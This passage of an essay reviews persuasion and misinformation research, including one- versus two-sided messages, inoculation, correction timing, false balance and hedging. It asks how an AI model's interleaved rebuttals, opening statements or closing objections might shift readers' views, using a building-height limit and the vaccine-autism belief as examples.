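The war ended in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe, so the men who changed their minds as the Army hoped moved further from the truth. The experiment, like nearly all the research that followed, measured persuasion, and a more persuasive message doesn't necessarily leave people better informed.

### Objections with and without answers

Reviewers explained the results of later experiments by distinguishing messages that answer the objections they mention from messages that don't. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared both kinds with one-sided messages. Messages that answered the objections (refutational two-sided messages) persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that left the objections unanswered (non-refutational two-sided messages). The effects were consistent across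 the 17 different messages tested.

Allen's 1991 review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, produced the same ranking. Allen also tested whether the best choice depends on how favourable the audience is initially, as the wartime results suggest, but the combined studies didn't support this. So the Army experiment's best-known lesson, that two-sided messages suit opponents and one-sided messages suit supporters, has less support than the finding about answering objections.

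O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the main results of his 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. In 42 studies, messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. In the other 65, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of −0.05. This pattern holds outside consumer advertising, in subjects such as politics and health. In advertising, admitting a small fault without answering it doesn't reliably make a seller less persuasive.

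To express these correlations as percentages, suppose equal numbers of people read each version of a message and half of all readers agree with it afterwards. A correlation of 0.08 then means that 54 per cent agree after the refutational version and 46 per cent after the one-sided version. A correlation of −0.05 means that 47.5 per cent agree after the non-refutational version and 52.5 per cent after the one-sided version. The gaps are smaller if agreement is rarer. If only a fifth of all readers agreed, a correlation of 0.08 would mean a gap of about six percentage points instead of eight.

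One explanation for the advantage of refutational messages is that people discount what a speaker says when they suspect the speaker is hiding something. Mentioning the other side reduces that suspicion, but it also gives the audience a reason to disagree, which remains unless the speaker answers it.

### The same form for the other side

An interleaved AI answer has nearly the same form as a refutational message, but for the opponents of the requested view. The argument about street life from the three-storey case shows this. A supporter of the limit who wanted to deal with an objection might write:

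> Some people say that a low limit means fewer people on the street. But closely packed terraces can house many people, and low buildings keep them in touch with the street.

An opponent of the limit, using the same method, might write:

> Some people say that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street. But a low limit means fewer people on the street.

A model that interleaves rebuttals would write:

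> Low buildings keep residents in touch with the street. However, a low limit means fewer people on the street.

The model's version differs from the opponent's mainly in leaving out "Some people say that". Both give the supporters' claim and the critics' answer, but no reply from the supporters. The user asked for the supporters' case, but the answer is structured the way persuasion researchers would recommend to the critics.

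If readers respond to that structure as people did in the sidedness studies, the answer should leave them less favorable to the requested view than a plain exposition would. This is an inference, because the studies compared messages that argued for the same conclusion. Here, the plain exposition works as a one-sided message for the height limit, while the interleaved answer works as a refutational message against it.

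For the same reason, we can't use O'Keefe's correlation of 0.08 to predict how large the gap should be. It measures how much a speaker gains by answering opponents instead of ignoring them. The gap between the plain and interleaved answers also depends on how much each one changes readers' agreement with the limit. If the plain exposition raised agreement by four percentage points and the interleaved answer lowered it by three, the gap would be seven points. If the interleaved answer had no effect, the gap would still be four points.

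The weak form of the prediction is that readers of the interleaved answer agree with the view less than readers of a plain exposition do, and the strong form is that they agree with it less than they did before reading anything. The weak form needs much less evidence, since it would hold if the rebuttals cancelled only some of the plain exposition's effect. It also follows if we treat the interleaved answer as a non-refutational message *for* the requested view, because the objections go unanswered. In that case the gap is probably small, around O'Keefe's five percentage points. Only the comparison with an opponent's message supports the strong form.

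A shift in either direction is a side effect for someone who asked only what the supporters think, but a plain exposition can cause one too. Joseph Klapper, in a review of mass media research that Schramm also reprinted, reported that people with no opinion on an issue tend to adopt the one a persuasive message promotes, while people who already have an opinion usually change only how strongly they hold it. A user who is new to height limits might therefore come to support them after reading a plain case for them. Rebuttals could offset that, but not necessarily by the right amount.

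### How far the comparison holds

In a mirror image of the sidedness studies, the critics would be open advocates, but a user may not see an AI model as one. A user who asked for the case for height limits may take the "However" sentences as neutral information, or as the sort of disclaimer that companies add to everything. The first reading should make the rebuttal more persuasive, since people may accept a rebuttal more readily from an informant than from a campaigner. The second should make it less persuasive, since people tend to ignore routine disclaimers. Hovland and colleagues found that an Army film changed fewer opinions among soldiers who thought its purpose was propaganda than among those who thought it was meant to inform. This is only suggestive, because suspicious people may be harder to persuade of anything. But it gives no reason to think that a rebuttal is less persuasive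 when the reader doesn't notice an advocate behind it.

Messages written by AI are also about as persuasive as those written by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied a good deal between studies, so AI may do better or worse in particular settings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models become less persuasive when people see them as politically biased, so this may be one such setting.

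The quality of the rebuttals is a better reason for doubt. In the three-storey example, the answer explains the supporters' point about neighbours but only asserts the rebuttal that fewer people will be on the street. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe reported that messages were more persuasive when they spelled out the reasoning behind an argument (an average correlation of 0.14 across 18 studies) and when they stated their overall conclusion (about 0.10 across 17 studies). An interleaved answer is a poor example of a refutational message because it usually does neither for the critics. Its rebuttals are short, and it never concludes that cities should reject the limit.

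A poor rebuttal should be especially unlikely to persuade careful readers. O'Keefe noted that the more thought people give to a message, the more the quality of its arguments matters. A user who thinks about the claim that widely spaced towers let in as much sun may realise that few cities have the land to space them that way. She might even decide that the critics have no better argument, and end up more sympathetic to the limit than if she had read an explanation without a rebuttal.

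Readers may also notice what a two-sided text leaves out. Neither Army recording mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. When Hovland and colleagues asked the men which important facts were missing, 23 per cent of those who heard the two-sided recording named Soviet help, against 13 per cent of those who heard the one-sided one. The omission also seems to have made the two-sided recording less persuasive. Among men who expected a short war, its advantage over the one-sided recording was 16 percentage points for those who weren't counting on much Soviet help, but only 7 for those who were. The researchers concluded that a message that appears to cover both sides must include every important opposing argument, or it may backfire.

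An interleaved answer risks leaving out arguments for the requested view. Someone who supports height limits because she likes to see the sky will notice if the answer rebuts three other reasons and never mentions hers. The rebuttals may not change her opinion, since none of them addresses her reason. A newcomer can't tell that a reason is missing, and may conclude that the critics have answered every argument for height limits.

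Length complicates the comparison too. Adding a rebuttal to each of the three points makes the interleaved version about two-thirds longer than the plain one. If readers agreed with the view less after the longer version, the rebuttals might have convinced them, or they might have tired and paid less attention to the supporters' points. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding neutral material to the plain version until both versions were the same length.

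O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) give the most general reason for caution in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each on a different persuasive choice, such as telling a story or asking rhetorical questions, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. The typical choice made little difference, with a median correlation of about 0.10. The choice between one-sided and two-sided messages had the smallest average effect of the 30, at −0.002, because the gains from two-sided messages that rebut opposing arguments roughly cancel the losses from those that only mention them.

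The effects also varied greatly. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated *prediction intervals*, which give the range in which the result of a new study is likely to fall. For sidedness, the interval ran from −0.277 to 0.273. If half of all readers agreed with a message, agreement with its two-sided version might be anywhere from 28 percentage points lower to 27 points higher than with its one-sided version. Some of this spread comes from mixing refutational and non-refutational messages, but narrowing the conditions rarely made the direction of the effect predictable. Of 93 averages that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated for particular kinds of message or audience, 90 still had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions. So a developer can't predict from even a sound average how a particular set of rebuttals will affect a particular group of readers.

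Giving more evidence did consistently help persuasion, with a correlation of 0.225 and a prediction interval entirely above zero. The only other choice with such an interval was disrupt-then-reframe, in which the speaker says something odd and then rephrases the request. If the same holds for AI answers, readers' beliefs may depend more on how much evidence each side gets than on whether the answer includes rebuttals. An interleaved answer could still favour the supporters if it gives a reason and an example for each of their points but only one line to each critic.

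O'Keefe and Hoeken stress, however, that their figures compare two messages with each other and don't measure how persuasive either one is. Their small numbers therefore don't limit the predicted gap. Two ways of arguing for height limits may work equally well and both change many minds. An interleaved answer that worked as a case against the limit would support the opposite side from a plain exposition, and that difference could matter far more than any choice of style.

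### Resistance to the view later on

An interleaved answer may also affect how the user responds when she next meets the view. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed *inoculation theory*. It predicts that people who read a weak version of an argument along with a refutation will be better able to resist a strong version later, much as a vaccine containing a weakened germ helps the body fight off a stronger one.

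McGuire tested this on beliefs that people had hardly ever heard anyone question, such as the idea that you should brush your teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read brief arguments against it with refutations. When they later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the refutations held on to it better, even when the attack used arguments that the refutations hadn't covered. McGuire proposed that a mild challenge shows people that their belief is vulnerable, so they start to think of ways to defend it.

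An interleaved answer can act like a vaccine against the view the user asked about, because it presents a weak version of that view together with a rebuttal. The user reads a one-line version of the argument about sunlight, followed at once by a reply about widely spaced towers. Months later, a neighbour who has studied the shadows on their street makes the argument properly. The user may think she has heard it before and knows what is wrong with it. She would then be resisting a case she has never seen at full strength, even though she once asked an AI model to explain it.

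It is uncertain whether a short statement and a short rebuttal are enough to inoculate a reader. McGuire's participants had a belief to protect, but many users who ask about height limits have no opinion yet. Inoculation also depends on the reader feeling that her belief is under threat, and an explanation she asked for is unlikely to feel like an attack. The rebuttal also has to be convincing, and a vague "However, critics disagree" gives her nothing to use against the neighbour's argument.

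Still, a two-sided message can protect an opinion that people have only just acquired. Lumsdaine and Janis showed this in 1953 with broadcasts arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. At first the one-sided and two-sided broadcasts were about equally persuasive. A week later, some listeners heard the opposite case. Those who had heard the one-sided broadcast mostly lost their new opinion, while those who had heard the two-sided one mostly kept it. So if an interleaved answer turns a newcomer against height limits, she may be hard to win back, even if a test right after reading shows only a small shift.

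A plain exposition leaves the user more open to adopting the view and to abandoning it later. If it persuades her, she has no replies ready for critics and may well change her mind again. A faithful explanation that includes the supporters' own replies to objections could have a more lasting effect, because it would prepare her to resist arguments against the limit. That side effect seems acceptable when the replies are part of what supporters believe, but it means that the most complete account of a view may also be the most persuasive.

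### Experiments with AI models

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these predictions, reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Each participant judged some proposals straight away and others after a three-minute conversation with an AI model. In some conversations the model had hidden instructions to argue one side, in some it had instructions to present both sides, and in others it simply discussed the topic.

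Models that argued a side moved people's stances 10.6 percentage points further towards it than models left to discuss the topic naturally. Neither the natural conversations nor the two-sided ones had a detectable effect. After a two-sided conversation, people were about as likely to support a proposal as people who hadn't talked to a model, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain. If half of the people who had no conversation supported a proposal, support after a two-sided conversation could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 56 per cent.

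These results fit the weak form of the prediction. A model that gives one side shifts opinion towards that side, and a model that gives both sides leaves opinion roughly where it was, so adding the other side should reduce agreement compared with presenting the case alone. The results don't support the strong form, but no condition tested it by having the model state a view and rebut it point by point. A model told to present both sides can end with either one, whereas an interleaved answer always ends with the critics' reply.

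The effect of one-sided arguments may also be smaller when the user has asked for them. Participants in Aldahoul and colleagues' study had what looked like an ordinary informational chat and didn't know the model had instructions to take a side. The researchers suggest this may have made them less wary than an openly persuasive message would have. Someone who types "Explain the case for a three-storey limit" knows she is about to read one side. She is also reading a text rather than discussing it, so she has less chance to raise objections and hear replies to them.

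Participants' views shifted less when the model argued against their own party. This contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, and they treat it as a result to replicate. If it holds up, explaining an opposing party's position would do little to persuade readers even without rebuttals, which would weaken the case for adding rebuttals. Participants' familiarity with AI, interest in politics and news habits did not reliably affect how much their views shifted.

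Two other recent experiments could be combined to test directly whether balance changes readers' beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message written by an AI model or having a conversation with one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* used one-sided and balanced AI answers on 20 political issues, but measured only approval. A new study could ask the first experiment's attitude question before and after participants read the answers from the second. Adding an answer that states one side and rebuts each point would test the role reversal itself.

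Such a test would also need to follow people for longer. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded stances immediately after a single conversation, and expect the effects to fade. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, credible sources lost some of their influence over four weeks and less credible ones gained some, until the two were almost level. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers still remembered the arguments but had stopped connecting them with their sources. Similarly, a user might remember the argument that low buildings bring neighbours together but forget the rebuttal. She could also forget the argument and remember only that something was wrong with the idea.

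## Placing the reply before, within or after the view

Readers may remember more or less of a rebuttal depending on when they read it. Researchers have tested this most directly with fact-checks, because social media companies want to know whether a warning should come before, beside or after a false story. Others have studied whether the first or last speaker has the advantage in debates and trials. The fact-checking results apply less well to disputes over values, such as the one about building heights, because there may be no mistake to correct.

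### Labels on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and asked them to rate the accuracy of each. A control group saw only the headlines. The rest also saw a tag reading "true" or "false" just before each headline, alongside it, or just after rating it. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

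Tags shown after the headline worked best, reducing mistakes a week later by 25.3 per cent compared with the control group. Tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6 per cent. Tags shown first increased mistakes by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7 per cent in the other. Co-activation would predict a better result for tags shown alongside, since they bring the claim and the correction to mind together. Brashier and colleagues think the later tags acted as feedback. Someone who has just rated a headline as probably true is surprised to learn that it is false, and remembers the tag better. When "false" comes first, people may hardly read the headline.

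But much of the advantage came from the true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown alongside or afterwards reduced belief by similar amounts, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The feedback account also requires the reader to have made a judgement, and people reading an explanation of a view don't stop to rate each sentence. Brashier and colleagues expect a smaller advantage among people who scroll past headlines without judging them.

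In these experiments, "after" meant after each headline, so the most successful arrangement looks more like placing replies throughout a view than placing them all at the end. Nobody read all 36 headlines and then a block of corrections. The least successful arrangement put a separate tag before every headline, which is quite different from putting one sentence at the start of an answer.

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, got a different result. They had good reason to expect early warnings to work, because an earlier meta-analysis had found that belief in a discredited message doesn't rise again if people learn of the problem before reading it. Participants read 15 headlines, three invented by the researchers. A warning that the story was false appeared before, below or after each invented headline, and 418 people completed a second survey two weeks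 later.

At first, people who saw the early warning rated false stories that suited their politics 1.3 points lower, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't yet seen a warning. Two weeks later, most of this benefit had gone. The early warning was not detectably better than the late one, and only about 0.3 points better than the warning below the headline. Whatever the timing, participants ended up believing an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories.

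The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Grady and colleagues put a full-sentence warning, which people had to click past, on only the false stories, while Brashier and colleagues put a one-word tag on every item. Grady's groups were also much smaller, with about 140 people each, and there was no comparison group that never saw a warning. A later experiment in four European countries, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, found a slight advantage on some measures for corrections shown after a misleading article. But the early and late messages had different content, so timing may not explain that advantage.

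The larger study gives a fair reason to prefer putting a correction after the claim when the corrections are bare labels on separate claims. It doesn't establish a general rule about whether replies should come early or late.

### The first word and the last word

In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell published an experiment on whether speaking first or last is more persuasive. They used edited transcripts from a lawsuit over a faulty vaporiser. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* explains that they put all the plaintiff's material in one block and the defence's in another. They varied which side came first, whether the second followed at once or a week later, and whether people gave their opinion straight afterwards or after another week. The table shows which side had the advantage.

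| | Opinion given straight after the second side | Opinion given a week after the second side |
|---|---|---|
| **Second side follows at once** | Neither | First side |
| **Second side follows a week later** | Last side | Neither |

A *primacy effect* is an advantage for the side presented first, and a *recency effect* is an advantage for the side presented last. Miller and Campbell explained the pattern by the way memory fades, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a week separates the two sides, the first has already faded when the second is presented, so a judgement made right afterwards favours the second. After another week, both have faded and the advantage is gone. If the second side directly follows the first, the two fade together. Miller and Campbell assumed that the first side also has a small advantage of its own, which appears only once both have faded.

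A user who reads an answer with objections at the end gets both sides within a minute or two, which corresponds to the top row of the table. If she decides immediately, neither side should gain from the order. If she thinks about height limits again a week later, the supporters should have a slight advantage because their case came first. So putting the objections last doesn't automatically help the critics. It would be more likely to help them if she asked for the case today, asked for the objections next week, and decided as soon as she read them.

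This prediction rests on one experiment with long blocks of trial evidence, and order effects are known to vary from study to study. The encyclopaedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes the research that Hovland and his colleagues at Yale began after the Second World War. Many studies found that the first arguments had more influence, others found that the last did, and some found no effect of order.

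An interleaved answer alternates between the view and its critics, with the critics ending each pair of sentences. This may matter if the reader revises her opinion as she goes along, as some of the mock jurors did. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn modelled this step-by-step judgement in 1992 and predicted recency effects. A point in favour raises the reader's opinion, which leaves the next objection more room to lower it. Repeating this three times in one answer could favour the critics more than a single block of objections at the end would. It could also make no difference, since readers who asked for an explanation may not be updating an opinion at all.

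### When a correction doesn't replace the mistake

Explaining a view without rebuttals or caveats is hardest to defend when the view rests on false factual claims. A supporter of height limits may be wrong about their effect on a street without harming anyone, but a parent who asks why people think a vaccine is dangerous, and comes away believing it, may leave a child unprotected. Corrections are the obvious remedy, though they often work less completely than their writers hope.

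Psychologists use the term *continued influence effect* for people's tendency to keep using information in their reasoning after a clear correction. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a story about a warehouse fire. They first read that a cupboard had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. The correction had left the smoke unexplained. People relied on the paint less when they also learned of another possible cause, such as arson.

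Brashier and colleagues think that people store both the claim and the correction, and that the correction fades faster. The experiments in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* fit this account. People gave false details in their answers less often when they could remember that there had been a correction. Brashier and colleagues doubt another explanation, that people refuse to accept the correction, because a warning given in advance should then work best, when readers have no belief to give up.

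If the trouble is a weak memory of the correction, its content should matter at least as much as its place. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared corrections that began with the mistake and corrections that began with the truth. They ran four experiments with almost 1,900 people in total, on subjects from climate change to hypnotism. In one, students on an online climate course learned equally well from lectures in either order. In another, people came back one or three weeks later, and those who had read the mistake first believed it slightly less. A third favoured the opposite order on one question, how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who read the truth first gave an average of 89 per cent, and people who read the mistake first gave 77 per cent. (The correction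 itself had given the figure as 97 per cent.)

Every format reduced belief in the mistakes wherever there was an uncorrected group to compare with. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, similarly concludes from the wider literature that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. Corrections work best when they give a detailed reason why the claim is wrong, and their presentation seems to matter much less.

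Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found a possible drawback. People who read only corrections of mistakes on a topic, and no true statements, believed true statements about that topic less weeks later than people who had read nothing. The researchers suspect this was partly because the test asked about true claims that this group had never seen. Still, someone who reads a "however" after every sentence may reasonably infer that every sentence was wrong.

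### Equal space for unequal sides

Readers also infer how many experts support each side. *False balance* means giving a fringe position the same space or standing as one that nearly all experts accept. It can mislead people even if every quotation is genuine.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people news articles on whether vaccines cause autism. Some articles had claims for and against a link, others had only one side, and a comparison group read about something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, apparently because they were more likely to think experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy*, an experiment published the same year, found that students who read a balanced article were also less inclined to vaccinate any children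 they might have.

The usual remedy is a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. A journalist who quotes two scientists can add that nearly the whole field agrees with one of them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested a strong form of this remedy by showing people exactly how a panel of economists had voted on a question. In one case, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Half the participants also read one short comment from each side.

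The two comments made people see less agreement among the economists, even though the true figures were on the same screen. The effect was large on questions where the economists nearly all agreed and small where they were split. People who read the comments also saw less reason to base government policy on the experts' near-unanimous opinions. Putting the figures before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement people saw. The order of the comments affected only people's readiness to base policy on the experts' view, which was slightly higher when the first comment came from an economist who agreed with the statement (a primacy effect).

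In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) found much the same with lie detection. Their 307 participants learned that nearly 90 per cent of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Opposing comments still made participants perceive less agreement among experts, and a warning about "fake debates" did little to prevent this.

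Other results are more encouraging. According to a summary by Northwestern University (2022), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that people gave less weight to climate change deniers when a reminder of what most experts think followed the deniers' arguments. This is compatible with Koehler's result because the comparisons differ. Imundo and Rapp showed that a statement of the scientific consensus helps readers of a contrarian argument, while Koehler showed that adding a matching pair of quotations to such a statement leaves readers worse off.

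Warnings have helped in some settings too. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 students a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. The debate made them less willing to get the vaccine. A short text beforehand, explaining how false balance works, reduced the damage to their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. A direct reply to the denier during the debate also helped. Inviting five scientists and one denier, instead of three of each, didn't reliably help, even when all the scientists spoke. Adding more critics at the end of an AI answer may therefore help the reader less than explaining which view the evidence supports and how strongly.

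The research on false balance also bears on the wording of an opening frame. "Supporters make the following case, which others dispute" is a fair way to introduce the case for height limits. Before the case against vaccines, the same sentence would mislead the user from the start by suggesting an open debate between two comparable camps. A closing block that began "Critics answer that" would suggest the same thing.

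### Why some people believe vaccines cause autism

Suppose a user asks a model to explain why some people believe that vaccines cause autism. Here is an answer with one clear statement at the start:

> Vaccines don't cause autism. Large studies have found that autism is no more common in children who had the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine than in children who didn't. The signs of autism often appear at around the age when children get the vaccine, so the two can seem connected. People who believe in a link usually point to three things. Many parents noticed the first signs soon after a vaccination. In 1998 a leading medical journal published a paper suggesting that MMR might be involved. In 1999 US regulators recommended removing a mercury-based preservative from children's vaccines.

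With a correction after every claim, the same material looks like this:

> Many parents noticed the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination. However, the signs often appear at the same age in unvaccinated children. In 1998 a leading medical journal published a paper suggesting that MMR might be involved. However, the journal retracted it in 2010. In 1999 US regulators recommended removing a mercury-based preservative from children's vaccines. However, this was a precaution, and autism diagnoses kept rising afterwards.

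The third arrangement gives the believers' three reasons first and moves the opening three sentences of the first version to the end.

The three reasons are all true, although the conclusion is false. Much of the history of the scare is also true. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the scare gathered pace in Britain in 2001, partly because the prime minister, Tony Blair, and his wife refused to say whether their son Leo had had his vaccinations. They admitted years later that he had been vaccinated on schedule, but their refusal did cause suspicion. Unlike the "false" tags in the headline experiments, which were attached to false claims, a "however" here follows a true claim and might lead a reader to doubt that the regulators ever made their recommendation.

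*Misinformation lingers in memory* reports a small experiment that comes close to testing interleaved corrections on the belief that vaccines are linked to autism. The experiment compared several ways of promoting vaccination, including a "myths vs. facts" format that set each mistake beside its correction. At a later test, people who had read this format believed in the link more than the control group did, by 0.8 points. But each group had only about 30 people, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no such backfire with a very similar format at delays of up to three weeks. The result is a reason for caution about interleaving but is too weak to rule it out.

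Some direct evidence supports stating the consensus plainly. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) reports an experiment in which some of the 206 American participants were told that 90 per cent of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. People who read such messages rated their belief in a link between vaccines and autism at 2.15 on average, against 3.07 in the control group, with higher numbers meaning stronger belief. The control group had only 43 people, and nobody read the believers' reasons alongside the message, so the experiment shows that stating the consensus can reduce belief, but not whether the statement should come before, within or after the view.

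The evidence doesn't clearly show whether a reply works better at the start or the end. Brashier's early tags did badly, but they were single words without reasons. Grady's early warnings did about as well as late ones after two weeks. Koehler's figures had the same effect whether they came before or after the comments, and Imundo and Rapp's reminder was effective after the arguments. Miller and Campbell's experiment slightly favors the start, because a reader who thinks back a week later may be influenced more by whichever side came first.

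The practical reasons for putting the correction at the start are stronger. A user who stops reading halfway will have seen it. She also reads the three reasons knowing that the conclusion is false, so she can focus on why they persuade people. The sentence about timing helps answer her question, because the coincidence of age is a large part of why parents make the connection. It also gives her another cause to put in place of the vaccine, as the evidence of arson did for readers of the warehouse story.

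A false statement among the believers' reasons still needs a correction where it appears. Some believers say that nobody has ever compared children who had the MMR vaccine with children who didn't. The model can report this and immediately add that researchers have made this comparison several times, including in a Danish study of more than 650,000 children. Refutation texts and late tags have worked for specific, checkable claims like this one. One closing sentence repeating what the evidence shows would probably satisfy Anthropic's rule about ending with objections.

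Nobody seems to have compared these three arrangements in a continuous explanation, whether from a person or an AI model, or checked whether readers could afterwards give the believers' reasons accurately. The longest delay in the placement experiments described here was three weeks. The experiments also don't show what a convinced believer does when an answer begins with "Vaccines don't cause autism". Schmid and colleagues deliberately left science deniers out of their samples because such people rarely change their minds. A believer might close the page after that first sentence, in which case a closing block would have been better for her, because she would have read a fair statement of her own reasons before reaching it.

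## Words of uncertainty

A model can qualify a view with a full sentence of correction, such as "Vaccines don't cause autism", or by adding a word or two to each claim. "May", "usually" and "supporters say" all make a sentence sound more careful, but each gives a different account of what supporters believe. Experiments suggest that the exact wording affects how readers respond.

### Whose doubt it is

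The table shows the landowner point from the three-storey case, slightly shortened, with different qualifications.

| Wording | What it reports |
|---|---|
| One limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty. | The claim, without saying whose it is |
| One limit for every plot *may* stop landowners from leaving land empty. | A doubt about the claim, without saying whose doubt it is |
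| One limit for every plot *usually* stops landowners from leaving land empty. | A more cautious claim, which is accurate if supporters allow for exceptions |
| *Supporters say that* one limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty. | That supporters make the claim, whether or not it is true |

If supporters are certain of the claim and the model adds "may", a user who later argues with a supporter will wrongly expect that person to admit the claim could be false. If supporters allow for exceptions and the model leaves out "usually", a single landowner who keeps waiting will seem to prove them wrong.

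Adding "supporters say" to a hedged claim doesn't fix it, because the doubt is then attributed to the supporters too, as in "Supporters say that one limit may stop landowners from leaving land empty." The model's own doubt has to go outside the reported claim, as in "Supporters say that one limit stops landowners from leaving land empty, but there is little evidence on this." If the model is unsure what supporters think, "supporters seem to believe" is the honest wording.

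### Tentative speakers

Research on hedging grew out of work on how people talk in court. The anthropologist William O'Barr studied over 150 hours of testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged and hesitated more than judges and expert witnesses. Researchers called this style *powerless language*. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by Oba and Berger, cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper, which found that this style tends to make speakers less persuasive.

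Most of the experiments behind that result added "uh" and other hesitations along with hedges, so it doesn't show that hedges caused the effect. The few that tested hedges alone had mixed results. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message with six different hedges was less persuasive than one with none, but a 2011 experiment found no effect.

The kind of hedge may explain some of the disagreement. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment by Durik and colleagues in which colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the speaker, but only if those people scored lower on a test of scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect.

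Oba and Berger compared 26 hedged versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill". Fifteen people used seven-point scales to rate how good the grill seemed and how likely they were to buy it. Hedges that implied a high probability scored about 5.0, compared with 4.4 for those that implied a low one. Personal hedges such as "I'd guess" scored slightly higher than impersonal ones (4.9 compared with 4.5), apparently because the speaker sounded more confident. The evidence from this study is thin because it used only fifteen raters and one product, but Oba and Berger report five further studies that support the same conclusions.

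If a model explaining someone else's view wrote "I'd argue", the user would think the view was the model's own. The model is therefore more likely to write "arguably", which is a less persuasive hedge. "Supporters think" attributes the claim to people who hold it, but it is unclear whether readers respond to it as they do to "I think".

### Doubt in science news

Hedging can also earn a speaker trust. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates a cancer research news article that contained no uncertainty, a little or a lot. The doubts came either from the scientists who had done the research or from outside scientists. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and the scientists who had done the research expressed it. The hedging had no general effect on how much the students learned.

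Later results are mixed. Gretton and Mastroianni report that when researchers repeated the study in shopping malls, hedging by the scientists responsible for the research raised the journalists' credibility but not the scientists' own. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes another experiment by Jensen and colleagues, in which trust in the medical profession rose when outside researchers expressed the doubts.

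For *Framing COVID-19 preprint research as uncertain* (2023), Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues showed Americans a news article about COVID-19 vaccine research in April 2021, as the vaccines were becoming widely available. People who read a hedged version had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine and found the scientists and the reporting less trustworthy. They may have wanted reassurance before deciding whether to get vaccinated, whereas Jensen's students had no decision to make.

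Jensen's first result suggests that an explanation should keep the hedges that supporters use themselves. Someone who says that a height limit "usually" works may seem more honest than someone who says it always does. For the same reason, adding hedges that supporters don't use can flatter them. If a movement is certain that its policy will work, a model that changes "will" to "may" could make the movement seem more measured than it is.

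### A range or a warning

A model can express doubt about a number in its view with a range or in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a series of experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the figure, another also saw its minimum and maximum, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

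Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with a verbal warning. Across four experiments, a verbal warning reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and a range reduced it by 0.15. The warning reduced trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had almost no effect on it. In a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

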